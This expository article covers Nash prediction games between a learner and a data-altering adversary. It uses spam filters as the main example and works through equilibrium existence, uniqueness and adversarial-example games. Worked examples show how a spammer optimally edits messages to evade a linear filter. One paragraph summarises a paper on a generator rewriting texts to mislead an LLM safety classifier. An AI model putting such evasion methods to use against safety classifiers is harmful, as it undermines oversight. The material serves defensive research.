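# Nash prediction games: when a learner and an adversary who alters the data have a unique equilibrium

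## Classifiers, evaders and Nash equilibrium

A Nash prediction game is a mathematical model of machine learning against an opponent. One player, the learner, chooses a classifier, which is a rule for sorting items into classes. The other player, the data generator, alters the items that the classifier will later sort. Neither player sees the other's choice before making its own. Brückner and Scheffer set out the model in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (2009) and asked when such a game has exactly one equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither player would gain by changing only its own. Their main example was email spam.

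Suppose a mail provider trains a filter on last year's messages, each labelled spam or non-spam. Trust in such a filter usually rests on the assumption that next year's messages will come from the same probability distribution, which spam senders deliberately violate. *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) describes how senders design message templates to get a low spam score from popular filters, then use networks of hijacked computers (botnets) to fill in the templates and mail them out. According to *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004), early learned filters worked well until spammers began to insert innocent words and break up suspicious ones with stray punctuation, and once the filters caught those tricks, the spammers found new ones.

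Retraining on newer mail is a reasonable response to ordinary data drift, but Dalvi and colleagues point out that spam changes in response to the filter itself, so a new filter leads to new spam. Card fraudsters similarly adjust amounts and merchants to avoid triggering a bank's alarms. Brückner's doctoral thesis, *Prediction Games* (2012), adds an unintentional case, in which viruses become resistant to the drugs that doctors choose with the help of a predictive model.

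### A linear filter and how it learns

The simplest way to represent a message numerically is to count its words, which gives a vector $x$ with one entry (a feature) per word. A linear classifier has one weight per feature, collected in a vector $w$, and scores the message by the weighted sum $w^\top x$. A positive score means spam (label $y = +1$), and a negative score means non-spam ($y = -1$). For example, if a filter has weight 2 on "prize" and weight −1 on "invoice", a message that contains "prize" twice scores 4, and the filter blocks it. If the sender keeps the sales pitch but adds five mentions of "invoice", the score falls to −1 and the message gets through.

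A linear model still leaves the learner some flexibility, because the features need not be raw word counts. With a suitable transformation of the message into features, a straight boundary between the classes in feature space can be curved in the original data.

To choose the weights, the learner uses a loss function, which measures how badly $w$ does on one message by comparing its score with the true label. The obvious choice is the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, but finding the weights that minimize it is computationally intractable in general (NP-hard). Practitioners therefore use smoother substitutes, such as the hinge loss, $\max(0,\, 1 - y\,w^\top x)$, in support vector machines and the logistic loss, $\log(1 + e^{-y\,w^\top x})$, in logistic regression. For the prize message, the padding raises the logistic loss from about 0.02 to 1.31 and the hinge loss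 from 0 to 2.

Low loss on the training messages is no guarantee of low loss on others, since a learner free to use any weights can fit accidents of the sample. A regularizer counters this by charging for large weights. An ordinary learner, one with no opponent, then minimizes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(w^\top x_i, y_i) \;+\; \frac{\rho}{2}\,\lVert w\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\ell$ is the loss function, $n$ the number of training messages and $\rho$ the regularization parameter, which sets how much the regularizer counts against the loss.

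This problem is convex. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points of its graph never runs below the graph, and any local minimum of such a function is a global one. The logistic loss is convex in $w$, and the squared length of $w$ is strongly convex, which means that it curves upward by at least a fixed amount everywhere. Their sum is therefore strongly convex too, so the ordinary learner has exactly one best $w$, and standard descent methods find it. This result does not carry over once a second player can move the data, and much of the mathematics of prediction games deals with that difficulty.

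### The terms of the game

From here on, let $x$ be the whole training sample and $\dot{x}$ the transformed sample, meaning the same messages after the data generator's changes. In the spam model, the data generator is all senders taken together, honest and abusive. The learner's action is $w$, and the data generator's action is $\dot{x}$. Each player has a cost function, $\theta_L(w, \dot{x})$ for the learner and $\theta_G(w, \dot{x})$ for the data generator, which is the sum of a loss on the altered messages and a regularizer. The data generator's regularizer penalizes changes to the messages, because a spammer gains nothing from delivering a message that has been edited until it no longer sells anything.

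Both costs depend on both actions, and with that the phrase "the best filter" loses its plain meaning. In general no single $w$ is cheapest against every $\dot{x}$. What remains well defined is a best response, the action that minimizes a player's cost given the other's action. A Nash equilibrium is a pair $(w^*, \dot{x}^*)$ in which each action is a best response to the other:

$$\theta_L(w^*, \dot{x}^*) \le \theta_L(w, \dot{x}^*) \;\text{ for all } w, \qquad \theta_G(w^*, \dot{x}^*) \le \theta_G(w^*, \dot{x}) \;\text{ for all } \dot{x}.$$

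A player that picks one definite action plays a pure strategy, and one that draws its action from a probability distribution plays a mixed strategy. Some games have an equilibrium only in mixed strategies. Loiseau's lecture course *Network Economics* (2016) gives a security example in which an attacker either attacks or stays away and a defender either monitors the network or does not. If the defender monitors, the attacker prefers to stay away. The defender then has no reason to monitor and stops, the attacker attacks, and the defender wants to monitor again, so no pair of definite actions is stable. In the example, the attacker gains 1 from an unseen attack and loses 3 if caught. The defender gains 1 from a catch, loses 3 from a missed attack and loses 1 from monitoring when there is no attack. In equilibrium, the defender monitors a quarter of the time and the attacker attacks a fifth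 of the time. Neither can then do better by changing its rate alone. Each player's rate depends only on the other's payoffs, because it must leave the opponent indifferent between its two actions.

Brückner and Scheffer restrict their players to pure strategies, so the learner commits to one $w$ and the data generator to one $\dot{x}$. This is less limiting than it might seem from the security example, because their players choose from a continuum and can settle on intermediate actions that are missing from a two-by-two table.

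In a zero-sum game, also called antagonistic, one player's loss is exactly the other's gain. The learner's natural choice is then the minimax strategy, the $w$ that minimizes its largest possible loss over the opponent's actions. A Stackelberg game changes the order of moves, not the payoffs. One player, the leader, commits first, and the follower sees the commitment and gives its best response. The leader anticipates this response and picks the action that gives it the smallest loss. The result is a Stackelberg equilibrium. For spam, it would describe a sender who can inspect the filter before writing the template.

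### Why uniqueness matters

A Nash equilibrium says which pairs of actions are stable, and nothing in its definition rules out several such pairs. A small invented game shows what goes wrong then. Two players each pick a number between −1 and 1, the first picking $a$ and the second $b$, at costs

$$\tfrac{1}{2}a^2 - 2ab \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac{1}{2}b^2 - 2ab .$$

Each cost is strongly convex in the player's own number, so each player has exactly one best response to any choice by the other, just as the ordinary learner has one best $w$. Yet the game has three Nash equilibria, at (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). Each player's cost is −1.5 at the outer two and 0 at the middle one.

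Now suppose the first player aims for the equilibrium (1, 1) and the second for the equilibrium (−1, −1). Together they produce (1, −1), which gives each of them a cost of 2.5, the highest possible in the game. A player who used minimax instead would have chosen 0 and had a cost of 0 whatever the other did. Brückner and Scheffer warn that when players in a prediction game follow different equilibria, the combination can have a higher cost than the worst-case solution. Brückner and colleagues add that the damage to either side can be arbitrarily large.

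Equilibria can also differ in quality, which adds to the difficulty of mismatch. The thesis plots a two-player game with smooth-looking cost surfaces and three Nash equilibria. Both players have higher costs at one of these equilibria than at another. Neither player has a way out of the worse one, because a player who changes strategy alone incurs a higher cost.

If the players in the invented game move in sequence, they no longer have a coordination problem, because the second player sees whether the first has announced 1 or −1 and answers with the same number. The game still has two Stackelberg equilibria, but the leader's loss is the same in both, which according to Brückner is true of Stackelberg games generally. Uniqueness therefore matters more when the players move simultaneously.

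When there is only one equilibrium, the learner can reason that a rational data generator will play $\dot{x}^*$, and that its own lowest-cost action against $\dot{x}^*$ is $w^*$. The data generator can reason the same way, and each expectation supports the other. Brückner and colleagues state that the argument also requires the players to move at the same time, to know both cost functions and both sets of possible actions, and to try only to keep their own costs low. These conditions are demanding for a mail provider and a crowd of spammers. If one fails, a unique equilibrium may still exist but be a poor guide. Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton (2010), in *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries*, observe that when one player follows the equilibrium and the other does not, both may do badly. Uniqueness is therefore best treated as a requirement that the learner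 can check mathematically before asking the harder question of whether a real evader (a person or program that changes its data to get past a classifier) behaves like the data generator in the model.

### From worst-case classifiers to prediction games

Most early methods that accounted for an opponent when training a classifier assumed the worst case. In 2002, Lanckriet and colleagues proposed the minimax probability machine, which takes the mean and covariance of each class as given and minimizes the largest probability of error consistent with them. In 2003, El Ghaoui and colleagues introduced a classifier that guards against any movement of the data within boxes around the training points. Globerson and Roweis let the opponent delete features in 2006, and between 2007 and 2010 Teo, Dekel and others allowed more general transformations. Brückner and Scheffer acknowledge that these classifiers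 beat learners that ignored the opponent.

They objected that an opponent's aims can conflict with the learner's without being their exact opposite. A filter may minimize its error rate while a spammer maximizes revenue from spam. In the 2012 paper's example, a fraudster's profit from stolen account details is not the inverse of a provider's goal of catching nearly all spam while blocking almost no legitimate mail. When a filter blocks a legitimate message, the provider suffers but the spammer earns nothing, yet a zero-sum model counts the provider's loss as the spammer's gain. A worst-case opponent also makes the most damaging change within its limits, even if the message no longer works as an advertisement. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues describe a spammer sending out a genuine call for papers from an academic journal, which would be hard to catch but would sell nothing. A learner that prepares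 for attacks nobody has reason to make may be less accurate on the mail it actually receives. As the 2009 paper acknowledges, however, minimax gives the lowest guaranteed upper limit on the learner's cost when the opponent's aims are unknown, and it can do better than Nash play against an opponent willing to hurt itself to hurt the learner.

Dalvi and colleagues had already given the two sides separate costs in 2004, in a game between a spam classifier and an adversary who incurs a cost for each change to a message. They proved that a Nash equilibrium exists in one special case, where the adversary can turn one message into another either at a fixed unit cost or not at all. They left the general question open, partly because there are so many possible classifiers. With $n$ yes-or-no features there are $2^n$ possible messages and $2^{2^n}$ ways to classify them, so five features already allow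 more than four billion classifiers. They also doubted that real opponents play optimally. Instead, they had the adversary respond to a filter designed without an adversary in mind, and then had the filter respond to that adversary. The exchange could in principle continue, but they studied mainly one move by each side. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, later proved for a zero-sum game with a linear classifier that alternating best responses may fail to converge even though a unique pure equilibrium exists.

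The 2009 paper replaced Dalvi's enormous list of possible classifiers with continuous weights and convex cost functions, which made finding an equilibrium a calculus problem. Researchers were also developing sequential games. In the Stackelberg game of Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues, the adversary moves first and the classifier adjusts to what it sees. Brückner and Scheffer published a game with the opposite order in 2011, in which the learner commits to a filter and the data generator responds with full knowledge of it. By then, Christian Kanzow, a mathematician at Würzburg, had found a flaw in the proof of the 2009 uniqueness theorem for the simultaneous game. He joined Brückner and Scheffer for the 2012 paper, which gives a revised theorem and derives from it two working spam classifiers, Nash logistic regression and the Nash support vector machine.

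## The two players' costs and moves

Brückner and colleagues build the game from two probability distributions. The labelled messages in the training sample came from $p$, and the messages the filter receives in use will come from $\dot{p}$. The data generator can turn $p$ into $\dot{p}$, as a spam sender does by rewriting a campaign template, whereas an ordinary learner assumes the two are the same.

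The term $\Omega_G(p, \dot{p})$ penalizes the adversary for changing the data. For spam, the penalty depends on how badly the change distorts what the sender wants to convey. It can also rule out some changes, such as turning a spam message into a legitimate one.

### From expected costs to costs on a sample

Ideally, each player would minimize its expected cost over future messages. For a new message with features $u$ and label $y$, those expected costs are

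$$\Theta_L(w, \dot{p}) = \mathbb{E}_{\dot{p}}\big[c_L(u,y)\,\ell_L(w^\top u, y)\big],$$

$$\Theta_G(w, \dot{p}) = \mathbb{E}_{\dot{p}}\big[c_G(u,y)\,\ell_G(w^\top u, y)\big] + \Omega_G(p, \dot{p}).$$

Each player has its own loss function, $\ell_L$ or $\ell_G$, and its own weighting, $c_L$ or $c_G$, for how much each message matters to it. Neither player can calculate its cost, because nobody knows $\dot{p}$. A Bayesian game would address this by giving the players an explicit probability model of the future data, but Brückner decided against it because it would make the game far more complex. He adds that classifiers that model the whole data distribution generally do worse than those that model only how the label depends on the message.

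He and his co-authors use the training sample instead, and describe the data generator's move only by its effect on that sample. Each training message $x_i$ becomes an altered message $\dot{x}_i$ and keeps its label $y_i$. The costs of the game are then

$$\theta_L(w, \dot{x}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_{L,i}\,\ell_L(w^\top \dot{x}_i, y_i) + \rho_L\,\Omega_L(w),$$

$$\theta_G(w, \dot{x}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_{G,i}\,\ell_G(w^\top \dot{x}_i, y_i) + \rho_G\,\Omega_G(x, \dot{x}).$$

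The cost factors $c_{L,i}$ and $c_{G,i}$ are positive, and each player's factors sum to one. If they all equal $1/n$, the first term is the average loss that an ordinary learner minimizes. Unequal factors let a mail provider give more weight to legitimate messages, which can be critical to its business if lost, than to missed spam, which uses up processing and storage. A message's factors stay the same however the data generator edits it, so a spammer who shortens a bulky message does not lower its weight in the learner's cost, even though the shorter message would take up less storage.

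For the regularizers, Brückner and colleagues choose squared lengths:

$$\Omega_L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2, \qquad \Omega_G(x, \dot{x}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \dot{x}_i - x_i\rVert^2 .$$

A large $\rho_L$ keeps the weights small, and a large $\rho_G$ keeps the edits small. The data generator's regularizer represents a real expense that was already part of its expected cost. The learner's regularizer has no counterpart in $\Theta_L$ and is added only because the learner works from a finite sample.

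### A worked example of the data generator's move

Suppose the sample is just the spam message that scores 4 under the earlier filter, which has weight 2 on "prize" and −1 on "invoice". Let $\rho_G = 1$, and let the data generator's loss at score $z$ be $\log(1+e^{z})$, which rises with the score. If the data generator leaves the message alone, its cost is 4.02. Adding "invoice" five times, as before, lowers the loss to 0.31, but the edit now adds a penalty of 12.5, so the total cost rises to 12.81. Deleting both mentions of "prize" and adding one "invoice" gives the same score of −1 with a penalty of only 2.5, so the total cost is 2.81.

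A real spammer would probably prefer the edit with the larger squared distance, because the other one removes the sales pitch. Squared distance treats changes to all words alike, so it is a crude measure of how much an edit hurts the sender. Brückner suggests that experts who know which changes are likely could supply a better measure in fields such as network intrusion and card fraud.

With squared distance, the data generator's best response has a simple form. Setting the derivative of $\theta_G$ with respect to $\dot{x}_i$ to zero gives

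$$\dot{x}_i = x_i - \frac{n\,c_{G,i}}{\rho_G}\;\ell_G'(w^\top \dot{x}_i, y_i)\; w ,$$

where $\ell_G'$ is the slope of the loss at the new score, provided that the edited message stays inside the data generator's action set. Every message moves in the same direction, directly against the filter's weights. It moves further if its cost factor is large, if edits are cheap, or if the loss is still steep at its new score. In the example, the best response is to subtract about 0.66 times $w$, which brings the score down to 0.68 and the total cost to 2.19.

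The filter still blocks a message that scores 0.68. The data generator stops there because its smooth loss falls as the score falls, even while the message is blocked, whereas a real spammer gains nothing until the message gets through. The edited message also has a count of about two-thirds for each of the words "prize" and "invoice", which is possible only because the players can choose from a continuous range of values.

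### The transformed sample is not test data

The transformed sample $\dot{x}$ shows how last year's messages would look if the data generator's change had already applied to them. Brückner and colleagues warn against reading it as next year's mail. The test messages are new draws from $\dot{p}$, made only after both players have committed. A learner that fits $\dot{x}$ perfectly can therefore still do badly on the test messages, just as an ordinary learner can overfit its training sample.

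For the same reason, the solution does not show how to write better spam. Brückner looks for the learner's best action and does not model the process that will generate future messages. Once the learner has computed the equilibrium, it uses $w^*$ as its filter and no longer needs $\dot{x}^*$.

### One player for all senders

The game treats everyone who sends mail, including banks, friends, newsletter publishers and botnet operators, as a single data generator. Brückner justifies this by assuming that senders do not compete with one another. All of them want their messages delivered and suffer when the filter blocks one, whether or not it is spam. He merges the learners in the same way, so rival mail providers also count as one player.

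When the penalty for an edit depends only on the message concerned, as it does with squared distance, the data generator's cost splits into $n$ separate parts, so its best action is to make the best edit to each message. Brückner and colleagues point out that the game has the same equilibria as one between the learner and $n$ data generators, each in charge of one message. Although the model merges the senders into one player, the cost factors preserve some of the differences between them, since a blocked message may matter much more to one sender than to another.

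Every sender wants their messages delivered, so the data generator's loss does not depend on the label. It equals the loss a learner would have if every message were legitimate, $\ell_G(z, y) = \ell(z, -1)$, and it rises with the score.

| What happens | Learner's loss | Data generator's loss |
|---|---|---|
| The filter blocks spam | 0 | 1 |
| The filter delivers spam | 1 | 0 |
| The filter blocks legitimate mail | 1 | 1 |
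| The filter delivers legitimate mail | 0 | 0 |

On spam, one player's success is the other's failure. On legitimate mail, they win and lose together. (The actual game uses smooth losses, which a later section describes.)

The data generator can also edit legitimate messages, and lowering their scores would help the learner. In practice, few people write to their friends with a spam filter in mind, though newsletter publishers may. The model approximates this without a special rule because most legitimate messages already have low scores, where the data generator's loss is nearly flat and an edit gains it little. Under the conditions of the worked example, a message that scores −4 moves by only about 0.017 times $w$. When Brückner and colleagues used Nash logistic regression to compute equilibria on mail from a commercial provider, the data generator changed on average fewer than two words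 per legitimate message and more than fifty per spam message.

### Neither zero-sum nor cooperative

The shared interest in legitimate mail is enough to make the game non-zero-sum. Separate cost factors can also make it non-zero-sum, even when every message is spam. Suppose the sample contains a bulky spam message that earns its sender little and a small one that earns a lot. The learner gives them cost factors of 0.8 and 0.2, and the data generator gives them 0.2 and 0.8. Under the zero-one loss, a filter that blocks the bulky message and misses the small one costs each player 0.2. A filter that does the opposite costs each player 0.8, so both prefer the first filter.

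The regularizers alone would not have this effect. Subtracting the data generator's editing costs from the learner's cost would not change the learner's best response, because the learner has no control over $\dot{x}$. Likewise, subtracting a term for the size of the learner's weights from the data generator's cost would not change its edits. So if the two players' losses cancelled, the game would have the same Nash equilibria as a zero-sum game, whatever the regularizers. The case against worst-case modelling therefore depends on the losses and the cost factors. In their spam experiments, Brückner and colleagues had no information about individual costs and set every factor to $1/n$, so only the loss functions set the game apart from a zero-sum one.

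The game is also non-cooperative. The players cannot communicate while they decide, so they cannot agree on a plan, even for the legitimate mail that both want delivered.

### When it is rational to play the equilibrium

The argument for playing a unique equilibrium, outlined earlier, rests on conditions that Brückner and colleagues set out as four assumptions:

1. Both players act simultaneously.
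2. Both players have full knowledge of both cost functions, $\theta_L$ and $\theta_G$, and of both action sets.
3. Both players act rationally, in the sense that they try to secure their own lowest possible costs.
4. A unique Nash equilibrium exists.

The moves are simultaneous mainly in the sense that each player commits without knowing the other's choice. Brückner gives the example of a filter on a provider's outgoing mail. A customer who sends spam without allowing for the filter is likely to lose the account, and a provider that lets spam out risks having other providers block its server. Neither has much time to react after a mistake, so each has to anticipate the other. If the data generator can find out about $w$ before it acts, the Stackelberg game is the better model. If the learner can add the data generator's latest move to its training data and update $w$, Brückner and colleagues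 recommend modeling the interaction as a series of simultaneous games.

Full knowledge means that each player knows the other's cost function. The data generator's cost function contains the original sample $x$, the cost factors and the penalty for changing the data. A learner must therefore know how much each change adds to a spammer's cost, and a spammer must know the provider's training messages and how strongly the provider regularizes. A later section covers games in which the players are unsure of each other's costs.

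Rationality in this narrow sense excludes both malice and carelessness, so an opponent that would harm itself to harm the learner violates the third assumption. How well the first three assumptions fit depends on the application, and a later section compares them with the behaviour of real evaders. Whether the equilibrium is unique depends on the loss functions, the cost factors and the regularizers.

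### What the model leaves out

Real filters and spammers respond to each other for years, while the game lasts one round. Brückner treats the long contest as a sequence of separate games in which the players minimize only their current costs. They may learn from earlier rounds, but they do not sacrifice one round to gain an advantage in a later one. He argues that this is realistic because spammers typically rent a botnet for a batch of messages and want a profit from each campaign, and a provider cannot let its filter fail today to improve it later. His practical reason was that testing a strategy for a repeated game would require many rounds against a real data generator. The assumption rules out a spammer who sends messages only to learn what the filter blocks.

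The model also leaves out competition among senders. If one spammer's campaign used up the customers or tricks that another relied on, the cost of a message would depend on what other senders did, and a single player who minimizes their total cost would not represent them. Brückner leaves open how far his methods extend to three or more parties, and how that would affect the methods' accuracy and computing time.

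The data generator cannot change labels. The learner still incurs a loss for letting an edited spam message through, even when, as in the worked example, the edit has removed everything that made the message an advertisement. Only the penalty for editing discourages such changes. Fixed labels also fix the proportion of spam in the sample, so the data generator cannot respond to a filter by sending more spam. How much spam to send is the central choice in a 2005 game by Androutsopoulos, Magirou and Vassilakis, which Brückner discusses. There, spammers control the ratio of spam to legitimate mail, and recipients decide whether to read or ignore a message based on the filter's prediction.

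Every message in $\dot{x}$ is an edited version of an old one. Elsewhere in his thesis, Brückner remarks that the spam in a training sample may advertise watches, while later spam advertises drugs. The data generator could represent such a switch only as a very large edit of the watch messages, and its cost would include the whole distance, although writing a new template may cost a real spammer very little.

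## When an equilibrium exists, and when it does not

A prediction game can have a unique equilibrium only if it has one at all. Brückner and colleagues prove that it has at least one under three conditions:

1. Both loss functions are convex and twice continuously differentiable in the score, which means that their slope and curvature change without jumps.
2. Both regularizers are strongly convex and twice continuously differentiable, the learner's in $w$ and the data generator's in $\dot{x}$.
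3. Both action sets are non-empty, convex and compact. A convex set contains the straight line between any two of its points, and a compact set is bounded and includes its edges.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a game that violates one of them may still have an equilibrium.

### From best responses to an equilibrium

The proof in the 2012 paper shows that each player's cost is continuous, and strongly convex in that player's own action. It then cites a textbook theorem that rests on a short argument.

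For any fixed $\dot{x}$, the learner's cost is continuous on a compact set, so some $w$ minimizes it. Strong convexity makes this $w$ unique, and it is the learner's best response, $b_L(\dot{x})$. The data generator likewise has exactly one best response, $b_G(w)$, to any weights $w$. This argument uses convexity only in each player's own action. Neither cost is convex in both actions together, because the score $w^\top \dot{x}_i$ multiplies them.

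The learner's best response also changes continuously with $\dot{x}$. Suppose a sequence of values of $\dot{x}$ converges to a limit. The corresponding best responses stay inside a compact set, so a subsequence of them converges to some $w'$. Because the cost function is continuous, no weights have a lower cost than $w'$ against that limit. The best response to the limit is unique, so it must be $w'$.

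Now combine the two best responses in one function,

$$F(w, \dot{x}) = \big(b_L(\dot{x}),\, b_G(w)\big).$$

This function is continuous and maps the compact, convex set of action pairs into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, it maps at least one pair to itself. At that pair, $w = b_L(\dot{x})$ and $\dot{x} = b_G(w)$, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. The argument does not limit the number of such pairs, and it also applies to the earlier invented game with three equilibria.

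An equilibrium can exist under weaker assumptions than the three conditions. The existence argument doesn't use derivatives, so it also works for the ordinary hinge loss, which has a kink. Brückner and colleagues require two derivatives because their uniqueness proof uses them. Plain convexity could also replace strong convexity. A player might then have several equally good responses, but these would form a convex set, and Kakutani's theorem extends Brouwer's to that case. Without convexity, an equilibrium may not exist, because a player's best response can jump from one action to a distant one and skip the point where the two players' best responses would have met.

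### Keeping the players inside large balls

Weights have no natural upper limit, so the action sets are not compact unless we bound them. In their experiments, Brückner and colleagues restrict each player to a ball of vectors whose squared length is at most a constant $\kappa$. They point out that $\kappa$ can be arbitrarily large, which makes the sets unbounded for practical purposes.

In some games, a limit like this creates an equilibrium that would not otherwise exist. Suppose two players pick numbers $a$ and $b$, at costs

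$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a-b-1)^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac{1}{2}(b-a)^2 .$$

The first player wants its number to be exactly 1 above the second's, and the second wants to match the first. No pair of numbers satisfies both, so the game has no equilibrium. If the numbers must lie between $-\kappa$ and $\kappa$, the game has an equilibrium where both players choose $\kappa$, and raising $\kappa$ only moves that equilibrium to the new bound.

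The prediction game with logistic loss does not have this problem, because the regularizers already limit the learner's weights and the data generator's edits. If the learner sets all its weights to zero, every message scores 0 and the learner's cost is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, whatever the data generator does. The learner's best response cannot have a higher cost than that, so $\tfrac{\rho_L}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ is at most 0.69. With $\rho_L = 1$, the length of $w$ is at most 1.18. With equal cost factors and $\rho_G = 1$, the data generator's best response moves each message by $w$ times the slope of the loss. That slope is always below 1 for the logistic loss, so no message moves further than 1.18 in equilibrium. If the balls are large enough to hold these weights and edits with room to spare, neither player's choice is on the edge, and the equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the game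 without balls.

### A game with two words

A spammer can write a sales pitch with word A or word B, and the learner's filter can block only one of them. The learner loses 1 if the message gets through, and the spammer loses 1 if it does not. If the filter blocks A, the spammer uses B. The learner then blocks B, the spammer switches to A, and the learner blocks A again. None of the four pairs of actions is stable, as in the monitoring game from Loiseau's lectures. This happens because each action set consists of two separate points.

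Now let the players randomize. The learner blocks A with probability $q$, and the spammer uses A with probability $r$. The filter then blocks the message with probability

$$qr + (1-q)(1-r).$$

If $q$ is above one half, the spammer always uses B, so the learner would do better to always block B. The same argument with A rules out $q$ below one half. An equilibrium therefore requires $q = \tfrac{1}{2}$, and the same reasoning gives $r = \tfrac{1}{2}$. In this mixed equilibrium, each player has an expected cost of one half. Randomizing makes an equilibrium possible because it restores convexity. The probabilities $q$ and $r$ can take any value from 0 to 1, and each player's expected cost is linear in each of them. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one mixed equilibrium.

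The same formula also describes a game without randomness. Let $q$ and $1-q$ be the filter's weights on the two words, and let $r$ and $1-r$ be the amounts of each word in a single message. The formula then gives the message's score, which the learner wants to raise and the spammer wants to lower. This game has a pure equilibrium at $q = r = 1/2$. These values match the mixed equilibrium, in which each message contains one word and gets through half the time. But in the pure equilibrium, every message contains equal amounts of both words and gets the same score, so a filter with a fixed cutoff blocks all of them or none.

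Brückner and colleagues rely on a similar relaxation. In their experiments, each feature is 1 if a word is present and 0 if it is not, so the set of possible messages is not convex. They let the data generator choose from a continuous set, which includes points that correspond to no real message. They expect the resulting filter to usually be more defensive than is optimal, but less defensive than a worst-case filter. They do not prove this, and giving the data generator more options does not necessarily hurt the learner, because the game is not zero-sum.

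### Counting mistakes

The zero-one loss jumps from 0 to 1 at the filter's boundary, so it is neither convex nor differentiable. This alone can remove the equilibrium, as in a small invented game where each message has a position on a line. One legitimate message stays at 0. Two spam messages start at 1, and the spammer can move each of them anywhere between 0 and 1. The learner picks a threshold $T$ between −1 and 1, and the filter blocks every message above $T$. The learner loses 1 for each mistake. The spammer loses 1 for each blocked message, plus half the squared distance it moves each message.

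- If $T$ is above 0, the spammer places both messages exactly at $T$, where they get through. The learner can then lower $T$ slightly and block both.
- If $T$ is 0, the spammer moves both messages to 0, on top of the legitimate one. The learner then prefers a threshold below 0, because blocking all three messages is one mistake and delivering all three is two.
- If $T$ is below 0, the filter blocks everything. Editing is now a waste, so the spammer leaves both messages at 1, and the learner can raise $T$ to 0 and make no mistakes.

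No choice of $T$ is stable, although both action sets are convex and compact. Suppose instead that both players have the logistic loss, with a message's distance above $T$ as its score, and everything else is unchanged. Each player's cost function is then convex in that player's own action, and the game has a pure equilibrium with the spam at about 0.31 and the threshold at about −0.49. At this threshold, the filter blocks all three messages, including the legitimate one. A threshold of 0.1 would make no mistakes against spam at 0.31, so a learner that cared only about the number of mistakes might still want to leave the equilibrium.

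### Small changes to inputs

Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier fail. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, studied them in a zero-sum game with zero-one loss. The learner can use any classifier whose boundary comes from a continuous score. The adversary can move every input by up to a fixed distance, and is penalized either for the share of inputs it moves or for the average distance it moves them. They proved that this game has no pure equilibrium.

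Pinot and colleagues' proof follows the same cycle as the threshold game. A penalized adversary moves only the inputs it can get to or across the boundary, which leaves a strip on one side of the boundary with no inputs from one class. The learner then does better by changing the label it gives to inputs in that strip, so the adversary's old edits are no longer its best ones. They conclude that adversarial training, which trains a classifier on attacks against itself, can never produce a perfect defence.

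This result depends on the penalty. Pinot and colleagues found that an example with two bell-shaped classes on a line has a trivial equilibrium when there is no penalty. The adversary pushes every input as far as it can towards the boundary, even where this achieves nothing, and the learner's best boundary stays where it was. Likewise, if edits in the threshold game carried no penalty, the learner could block everything while the spammer left both messages at 0, and neither would gain by changing.

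Pinot and colleagues also infer that the adversary always does strictly better when it sees the classifier first than when it has to commit first, but the lack of an equilibrium alone does not establish this. *Colonel Blotto with Battlefield Games* (2025) proves that a zero-sum game has an equilibrium exactly when the value of the game is the same whichever player commits first and each player has a strategy that attains that value. A game can therefore lack an equilibrium even when the two values are equal, if a player can approach its best result but never reach it.

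The distinction matters once the players randomize. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives an example on a line. Half the inputs have label −1 and lie at 0. The other half have label +1 and are split equally between −1 and 1. The adversary can move any input by at most 1. The learner has two classifiers, one that predicts +1 to the left of −½ and one that predicts +1 to the right of ½.

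Against either classifier alone, the adversary can make every prediction wrong. If the learner picks one by tossing a coin, the adversary has to send the inputs at 0 left or right without knowing which classifier the learner will use, and the error rate falls to three quarters. If the adversary always sends them to the right, the learner can switch to the left-hand classifier and cut the error rate to one half. If the adversary tosses a coin too, neither classifier has an error rate below three quarters, and the players are in a mixed equilibrium much like the one in the two-word game.

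Meunier and colleagues prove a general theorem for bounded losses, including the zero-one loss under mild continuity conditions. When both players can randomize, the value of the game does not depend on who commits first. The adversary always has an optimal strategy, because the set of distributions it can produce is compact. The learner's set of classifiers may not be compact, so the learner may only be able to approach its best result. The game therefore always has approximate mixed equilibria, and an exact one if the learner can attain its optimum. This is consistent with the theorem of Pinot and colleagues, which concerns players who cannot randomize. It does not fully settle the question they left open about randomized play, because the adversary in this game incurs no penalty for its edits.

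### Recent uses of the minimax theorems

Several newer papers get an equilibrium by letting the players choose probabilities. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) reduces part of its analysis to a minimax problem at a single input, where one side chooses a probability for each class and the other a weight for each class. A theorem by Ky Fan shows that the order of moves makes no difference.

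*Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (2025) describes a game closer to spam filtering. A generator rewrites texts to mislead a classifier and is penalized for straying from a reference model, much like the data generator's regularizer. The paper assumes finite sets of texts and a minimum probability for every label, and derives an equilibrium from von Neumann's minimax theorem. In this equilibrium, the generator randomizes over texts, while the classifier uses one set of label probabilities. The argument treats those probabilities as the classifier's action. Training a neural network, however, means choosing weights, and the loss is generally not convex in them, so the theorem does not carry over to the weights.

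A theorem by Glicksberg guarantees a mixed equilibrium without requiring convexity, as long as the action sets are compact and the payoffs are continuous. *DUEL* (2026) applies it to two neural networks that train against each other on reasoning about images, which is a different task from evasion. The paper argues that weight decay and gradient clipping keep the parameters in a compact set. This argument is loose, because weight decay only discourages large weights and clipping only limits the size of each step. The equilibrium that the theorem guarantees is also a probability distribution over networks, whereas training normally produces a single network for each player.

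### Finite sets of attacks and linear classifiers

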